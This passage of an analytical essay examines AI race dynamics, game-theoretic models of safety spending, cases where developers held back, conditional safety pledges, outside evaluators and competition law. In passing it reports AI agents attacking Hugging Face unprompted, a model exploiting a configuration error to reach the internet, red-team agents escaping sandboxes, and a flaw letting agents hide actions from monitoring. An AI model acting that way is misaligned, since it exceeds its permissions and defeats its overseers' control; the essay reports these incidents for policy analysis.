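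They then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Each setback affected only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test how people behave when an accident would ruin both sides.

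### Whether self-interest can stop a race

The risk of a shared disaster might give even selfish firms a reason to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. If they can see each other stop, each weighs the danger of continuing against the profit. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3% while its rival stood still. Then neither firm continues once the monthly risk of disaster is above 3%, because each knows that the other will stop too.

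This result depends on both transparency and trust. In the model, two firms may race until disaster strikes if news that one has stopped travels slowly enough, and they certainly will if each thinks the other is likely to be a firm that never stops. The result differs from Armstrong's because knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a firm to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. Faster news can still sometimes do harm, because each firm may wait to see the other stop first.

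*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research progresses. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Slowing to the safe pace lowers annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so the firms do better together at that pace if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year. When each firm chooses for itself, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the model focuses on if the risk is low, and is no longer stable if the risk is high. In between, either racing or a safe pace can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A safe pace is harder to maintain if firms can build up a lead in secret.

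*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that both players deploy early however large the disaster would be. Deploying early can make sense for a developer that expects its rival to deploy regardless, since waiting would not spare it the disaster. This reasoning is the replaceability claim with R equal to 1. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race and that people may overestimate the prize. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

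### What one developer can change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares restraint by one developer with a rule that binds them all. In his main example, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway as well, but the risk falls by much less than under the common rule, and with a different prize the rivals might not slow down at all.

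So in Gan's main example the replaceability claim is false, although one developer's restraint is a poor substitute for a rule. The figures are only illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chose how strongly they respond to the prize so that the model produced that share. The example therefore can't show that competition for a prize drives real developers.

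In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical number of firms above which all of them race, even though they expect to lose from reaching the goal. The paper also shows that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. A developer that left the race could therefore make it safer by reducing the number of competitors, even if the remaining firms hired all its staff. But in *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition may also lead some firms to hold back so that they can learn from a rival's experience.

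### How realistic the assumptions are

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each added unit of safety slows development by the same amount. Testing a finished model before release takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such delays risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. This gives a reason to expect a trade-off but doesn't measure its size. Some safety work also improves the product. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them less likely to produce harmful answers and better at following instructions. The trade-off is probably greatest for precautions that customers never notice, such as guarding against theft of the model or testing whether it would deceive its developers.

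Leads have often been short. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. If leads stay that short, being first is worth less than it is in the race models, which should make developers less willing to take risks to win. But a short lead also means a close rival, which makes the leader careless in Armstrong's model. And past leads are a poor guide to future ones if AI starts to do most AI research, because a few months' head start might then keep growing.

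These models of the race mostly leave out customers. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement. Investors sold because Bard looked worse than its rival, not because it looked dangerous. A business that buys an AI model will notice if the model deletes files, but not if it also helps a stranger make fake sexual images of someone. As with the garages that passed dirty cars, competition gives developers little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

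*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points to another of the model's assumptions, that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If each team instead kept a quarter of the prize's value after a disaster that mostly hurt the public, the leader's safety level in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The model therefore understates the danger from accidents that developers expect to survive.

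### When cooperation pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures are weaker for AI developers, so each may cut back on safety even if all would prefer that nobody did.

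"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if all of them are careful, lose little if only they are careful, gain little if only they race, and suffer if everyone races.

Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both race. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 12. Each developer then earns more by racing whatever the other does, so trusting the other to be careful doesn't give it a reason to be careful too. If liability cuts the lone racer's earnings from 12 to 8, a developer can expect to earn more by being careful when it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. That threshold falls to a half if a developer that is careful alone also earns 2 instead of 0, and to a third if mutual racing then earns each developer 3 instead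 of 4.

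## Judging cases in which AI developers held back

The race models have to assume how developers respond when one of them slows down. OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back several times since 2019, and these cases offer some evidence of how developers actually respond. For each case, it helps to ask what the developer withheld, who supplied it instead and how soon, whether the substitute had weaker safeguards, what rivals copied, and how much of this outsiders can verify.

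### Two early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. But two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's nine-month wait therefore kept this kind of model from the public for about six months. R was zero until August and close to 1 after that.

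The students' copy had no safeguards, but neither did GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Not all rivals were as cautious as OpenAI, and Salesforce published a slightly larger model that September. Outsiders could verify all of this because the models were public, but it is hard to say what the six-month delay achieved. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already available, so the delay may have postponed little harm.

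Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic could therefore have given the public a capable chatbot perhaps half a year before OpenAI did. This delay may have mattered more than the delay of GPT-2, since ChatGPT set off a commercial race that an earlier Claude might have started sooner. But Anthropic did not publicise its decision at the time, so no rival could follow its example, and outsiders have only its word that the 2022 model was ready to sell.

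### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to run its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

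OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Altman said the deal kept the same two limits. Critics replied that OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes, and that its limits mostly restated existing law, which allows a good deal of surveillance. Within days, OpenAI added stricter wording on surveillance.

The argument about OpenAI's terms is about the size of R. OpenAI replaced Anthropic's contract almost at once, although the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so the practical switch was slower. But Anthropic had been willing to keep the contract and had withheld only two uses of its model. If OpenAI enforces the same two limits, it supplies neither use, and R for those uses is zero unless another company provides them. If the critics are right, R could be anything up to 1. Outsiders can read the contract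 terms OpenAI has published, but they can't see how the military uses a model on a classified network.

Anthropic says the Pentagon's action has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it has challenged the action in two courts under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. The law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which she found did not include a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

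A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The second law applies to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

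So the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the broader bans are void for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

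The dispute differs from Baumol's account of competition, in which careful firms lose customers to cheaper rivals. Here a single powerful customer punished the supplier, and a willing rival made that easier. The punishment didn't ruin Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market in November. But if the September ruling stands, any company that trains limits into a model and sells it to the Pentagon risks the same punishment, and most have less money to withstand it.

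As for imitation, OpenAI at least felt it had to announce the same two limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting only in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company withheld the model from general sale and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

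This kind of restraint can work even if R eventually reaches 1, because the benefit comes from the head start. Suppose a software company needs ten weeks to find a flaw, fix it and get its customers to install the fix. A head start of twelve weeks protects those customers fully, while one of six weeks leaves them exposed for four weeks.

Anthropic's head start over other developers seems to have been a few months. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that American officials had found capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had led them to restrict Mythos Preview's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

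OpenAI delayed the full rollout of its rival model, GPT-5.6, and split it into restricted tiers because the government forced it to, not because of Anthropic's example. The government had already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. OpenAI had also begun limiting its strongest hacking tools to vetted users in February, two months before Mythos Preview appeared.

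Google is a better candidate for a company that imitated a competitor's restraint. In November it announced a cybersecurity version of its Gemini 4 Neon model for "trusted defenders" only, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google had been given access to Mythos Preview, so it had first-hand experience of a restricted release. But by November it also knew how officials had treated two of its competitors, and that alone would have been enough reason to restrict its own model.

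Outsiders could confirm that Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and they could inspect some of the repaired flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. They could not easily tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up by holding the model back. If the company lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone, it gave up less than it appeared to.

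The case suggests that R for a dangerous AI capability can stay well below 1 for some months, and for longer if a government also restricts rivals.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused one stage of training models meant for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

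In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws.

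OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Shutting down a system after a breach is also partly self-protection, because another escape could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing 11 days.

OpenAI may also have given up less than usual by pausing training. In early September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position can serve paying customers with some of the computing power that a pause frees. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision, but it is a reason to ask for figures.

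Outside checks have been partial. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

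OpenAI has also begun to publish a measure of its models' progress called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. These figures could eventually help outsiders see whether a developer has slowed down, but an 11-day pause would be hard to spot on a curve that covers many months, and OpenAI still takes the measurements itself.

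### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

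Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers have switched from making models more capable, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes that they will make up for some of the lost time.

It is less clear what Anthropic is withholding from customers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, but also that it kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

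The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This will probably delay that research by much less than 14 days. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. In two weeks with the old model, they would do what takes just under 12 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back about two days. If the new model doubled their speed, the wait would set them back a week.

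Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon, the latest, ranks third on an index that combines several tests of ability. None of these models replaces what Anthropic has delayed, because Google built them before the announcement and Anthropic's next model does not exist yet. But they show that Anthropic has a close rival that has announced no comparable delay. Google says Neon keeps the protections of its larger model, Carbon, against severe misuse. That claim rests on Google's own tests, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether its safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's.

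How long the six-week delay holds back the best available AI depends on Anthropic's lead over other developers. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is two months, the delay would hold back the best available AI for the full six weeks, but if it is two weeks, the delay would do so for only two. Nobody knows yet how long the lead will be, so R for this case is unknown.

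METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now brings about as much progress on those tasks as twelve weeks did then. Still, six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and in September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

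Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading isn't enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of other news, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors won't tolerate a pause of this length.

### Whether a careful leader pulls the others up

Amodei presents Anthropic's restraint as part of a race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Its responsible practices sometimes win it recruits, customers and favourable coverage, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He stresses that a race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

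Developers do copy some forms of restraint from each other. After Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, other leading companies published their own, though Anthropic later dropped one of its original promises, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Days after Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote that pacing was worth its downsides and that companies didn't need to wait for a law before acting, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

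The pauses fit the theory less well. OpenAI stopped some training in August, before Amodei called for slower progress, and stopped again in September because of its own security failure. Anthropic's delay came after both. The Hugging Face attack alarmed both companies and probably explains more about the pauses than either company's example does. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable AI should become but did not announce a matching delay.

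Amodei admits a tension in his argument. A company influences the others more when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Suppose a careful leader's example cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 8%, but competition with it makes AI reach a dangerous level four months sooner. If each lost month of safety research would have cut the risk by half a percentage point, the two effects cancel out. Nobody has measured either effect. A six-week delay can be worthwhile even if Anthropic has sped up the race overall, because it only has to be better than what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November. It is much harder to show that the race to the top is worthwhile, because that requires a comparison with a world without Anthropic.

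The delay is also hard to check from outside. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started pretraining, and a late delivery of chips could produce the same January date. The best evidence would be plans written before the company considered a delay and records of the computing power it used in the meantime. METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and an evaluator with similar access could probably settle the question.

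Published commitments are a poor substitute for this kind of access. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which all have public principles and ethics or safety teams. He concluded that these teams could usually advise but had little power to change or delay a launch, and that competition left them less time for review. He calls this *ethics suppression* and distinguishes it from adopting principles mainly for show.

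His method can't establish that competition was the cause. He chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics, so he couldn't compare them with companies that had less of either. He worked alone, sorting public documents and press reports into five categories, and interviewed nobody. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, yet drew much the same conclusion about it. Some of the events he discusses also happened well before ChatGPT intensified the race, such as Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021. He did not study Anthropic, so his work doesn't show whether a company that advertises its restraint does any better. His work is still a good reason to ask a developer when its safety team last stopped or delayed something, and whether anyone outside can confirm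 it.

Some critics suspect that established companies call for restraint to protect themselves from newcomers. Amodei replies that the California and New York laws Anthropic cites as examples spare smaller developers, because certain provisions apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute that this frees them from the burden. A company can be right that a rule is needed even if it gains from the rule, as with DNA suppliers that already pay for screening.

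It is more useful to look at which developers each proposal would put at a disadvantage. Mandatory audits costing every developer $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion, which favours the incumbent. A limit on how capable new models may be would disadvantage the leaders, because they would reach it first and have to wait while the others catch up.

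## Writing pledges that depend on what rivals do

A developer that fears falling behind can promise to hold back only if its rivals do the same. Whether such a *conditional pledge* works depends on what each side gains by breaking it.

Suppose two developers, A and B, get 4 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the one that races gets 3. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds, the same threshold as in the earlier example with liability. If A convinces B that A will hold back whatever happens, B gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so B does best to hold back too and A's pledge needs no conditions.

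If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing always gives the higher payoff, so if A pledges unconditionally not to race, B can race and get 5. A conditional pledge can remove that advantage if A notices quickly that B is cheating. If the payoffs are yearly rates and B starts racing in secret on 1 January, B earns at a rate of 5 until A finds out and joins in, and at a rate of 2 afterwards. B gains over the year only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. If A finds out after four months, B ends the year with 3 instead of the 4 it would have earned by not racing.

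That calculation holds only if A can catch up. If a secret four-month lead kept growing, as it might once AI does most AI research, A would find out too late to catch up.

A fine for racing can protect a pledge much as liability did in the earlier example. In this example, the fine must exceed 2 to make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does, or exceed 4 if the regulator catches only half of the offenders.

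The wording of a pledge also affects whether restraint ever begins. Two developers that each promise to hold back *once the other has done so* can keep their promises and still race indefinitely. If each promises to hold back *until the other stops holding back*, both start with restraint.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if the protections for the next level were not ready before a model reached it.

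The promise had a narrow exception from the start. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version of the policy greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also make the case to the US government for regulation.

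In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It argued that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if it stopped while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also admitted that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

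Anthropic still promises some things whatever its rivals do, mainly to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing its models, are now recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong protections and lower them if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer made its pledges this way, they could all wait for one another to add protections.

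One new clause works in the opposite direction. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own, provided the cost is comparable.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's, a minimum that Anthropic's second version lacked.

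Google DeepMind's framework has a broader condition. The company wrote in 2025 that some protections do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. The strictest limits in Meta's 2025 framework can also depend on rivals' models, because they apply to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that adds nothing to what people can already do with a rival's may fall outside them.

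### Whether such clauses excuse too much

The best argument for a competitor clause is that without one, a company may make a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They reason that a company in its position could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, although they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports that came with them.

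The argument against these clauses is that they write the replaceability claim into company policy, by assuming that one careless rival makes the company's own care pointless. Suppose a rival's unprotected model helps 100 attackers a year. If a second company drops its safeguards and the same 100 people divide their time between the two models, nothing changes. But if the second model is cheaper or better at the task, it may help another 30 people who could do nothing with the first, and the rival's carelessness doesn't excuse helping them. A company that wants to proceed also has a strong incentive to estimate the number of additional attackers at zero, as Williams and Freund point out about Anthropic's old exception.

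If any one rival can trigger the clause, having more rivals makes that more likely. If each of five competitors has an independent 20% chance of releasing an unprotected model, the chance that at least one does is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). The whole industry's standards then depend on its least careful member, much as they do in Dewatripont and Tirole's model of markets where customers prefer carelessness.

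Anthropic's new policy has a partial safeguard against self-serving estimates. If the company proceeds partly because it thinks it adds little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must approve the report containing that judgment. However, they can judge only the evidence the company gives them.

Not every retreat from a pledge is a response to rivals. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of protection, including detailed warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete found that in May 2025 Anthropic released a third-level model without publishing those warning signs first. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and did not invoke a clause about competitors.

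A better clause would specify a trigger that outsiders can confirm, such as a rival's release of a model that fails a particular published test. It would also specify which protection the company may then drop, which it will keep regardless, and who outside the company has to agree. Finally, it would require the company to restore the protection when the rival fixes its model, which none of these clauses clearly does.

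Even a good trigger is easier to write for releases than for training, because anyone can see when a rival releases a model but not when it starts training one. But in September Altman said that the older safety policies had focused on deploying finished models and that the industry now needed to make development itself safer, The Free Press Journal reported.

### Letting outside evaluators in

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company for a long period and report what they find, could close this gap. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them on 12 September 2026 and promised them "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

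By 15 October, six METR employees had desks and laptops at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which reviews the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

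These terms took some bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own reviewers. However, Anthropic requires its reviewers to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

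OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models might secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will check the quality of some of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

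Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, and no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say over who is on many of the teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

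Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a conditional pledge, this is the most important gap. If OpenAI promised to pause training while Anthropic did, METR could examine the one run it has access to and learn nothing about a second run elsewhere in the company. To confirm that a company is not doing something, evaluators need to see how it uses all its computing power. METR's position at Anthropic comes much closer to that, though it is only a few weeks old.

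The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence may have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less than Altman had pledged. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord in September. OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for the accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement left out. A company can use a weak standard shared with its rivals to justify retreating from a stronger one it adopted alone.

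### What rivals may lawfully agree on

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold some kinds of agreement illegal without considering whether they did any good, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

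Concern for safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied that anyone who thinks competition is bad for a particular industry should take the argument to Congress.

American companies have more freedom to develop technical standards together, if the process is open and fair. They may also lobby jointly for a law, and each may slow down on its own. A conditional pledge is somewhere between acting alone and agreeing with a rival. The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that publicly invited a competitor to raise prices with them, even when the competitor had not agreed. Nobody has tested whether "we will delay our model if you delay yours" would count as such an invitation,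 but a careful lawyer would worry that it might.

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. By contrast, in 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

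The requirement that consumers benefit can be hard to meet when a product harms people other than its consumers. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and farmers to replace ordinary chicken with chicken raised in better conditions. It found that the improvements would cost €1.46 a kilogram but shoppers valued them at only €0.82. An agreement that protected only people who don't use AI might fail for the same reason. Developers could answer that a catastrophe would hurt their customers as much as anyone else.

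Competition law in the United States and Europe probably allows AI companies to agree on common tests and ways of reporting accidents. Agreeing to delay models or cap their abilities is much riskier. So is telling a rival when the next training run will start, although a conditional pledge may depend on that information. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said that developers could start giving the public more assurance without an exemption from competition law. According to Inc. Russia, however, he has also said that a slowdown must not look like collusion between the leading laboratories. The two positions are compatible if Altman means measures that each company can take alone.

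### Why both companies want common rules

A law avoids most of these difficulties, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. It can also provide the inspections and fines that a private pledge lacks.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five-part legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and make companies meet safety thresholds before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it considered unsafe, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. According to thezvi, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they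 comply.

On the same day, Anthropic itself promised to wait 14 days. The legal wait would be four to six times as long. The gap roughly indicates how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals have to accept it too, though there may be other reasons for it, since Amodei calls the voluntary measures first steps.

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November, written by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They complain of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, so that more cautious developers don't lose out. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

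The text mentions no law, regulator or penalty, so it proposes shared standards rather than the compulsory ones Amodei calls for. In the payoff example, a shared standard is enough if a lone racer gets 3, but not if it gets 5. The proposed measure also needs work, because OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, and a model's perplexity score depends on the text it has to predict and how the developer divides that text into units. Two companies' scores are comparable only if both use the same method on the same text, and that text was in neither model's training data.

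Both companies also make a promise that doesn't mention rivals. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Neither says what evidence would be enough. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to be more precise and say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer and country. If he said yes, the others would at least know what they would get in return for agreeing.

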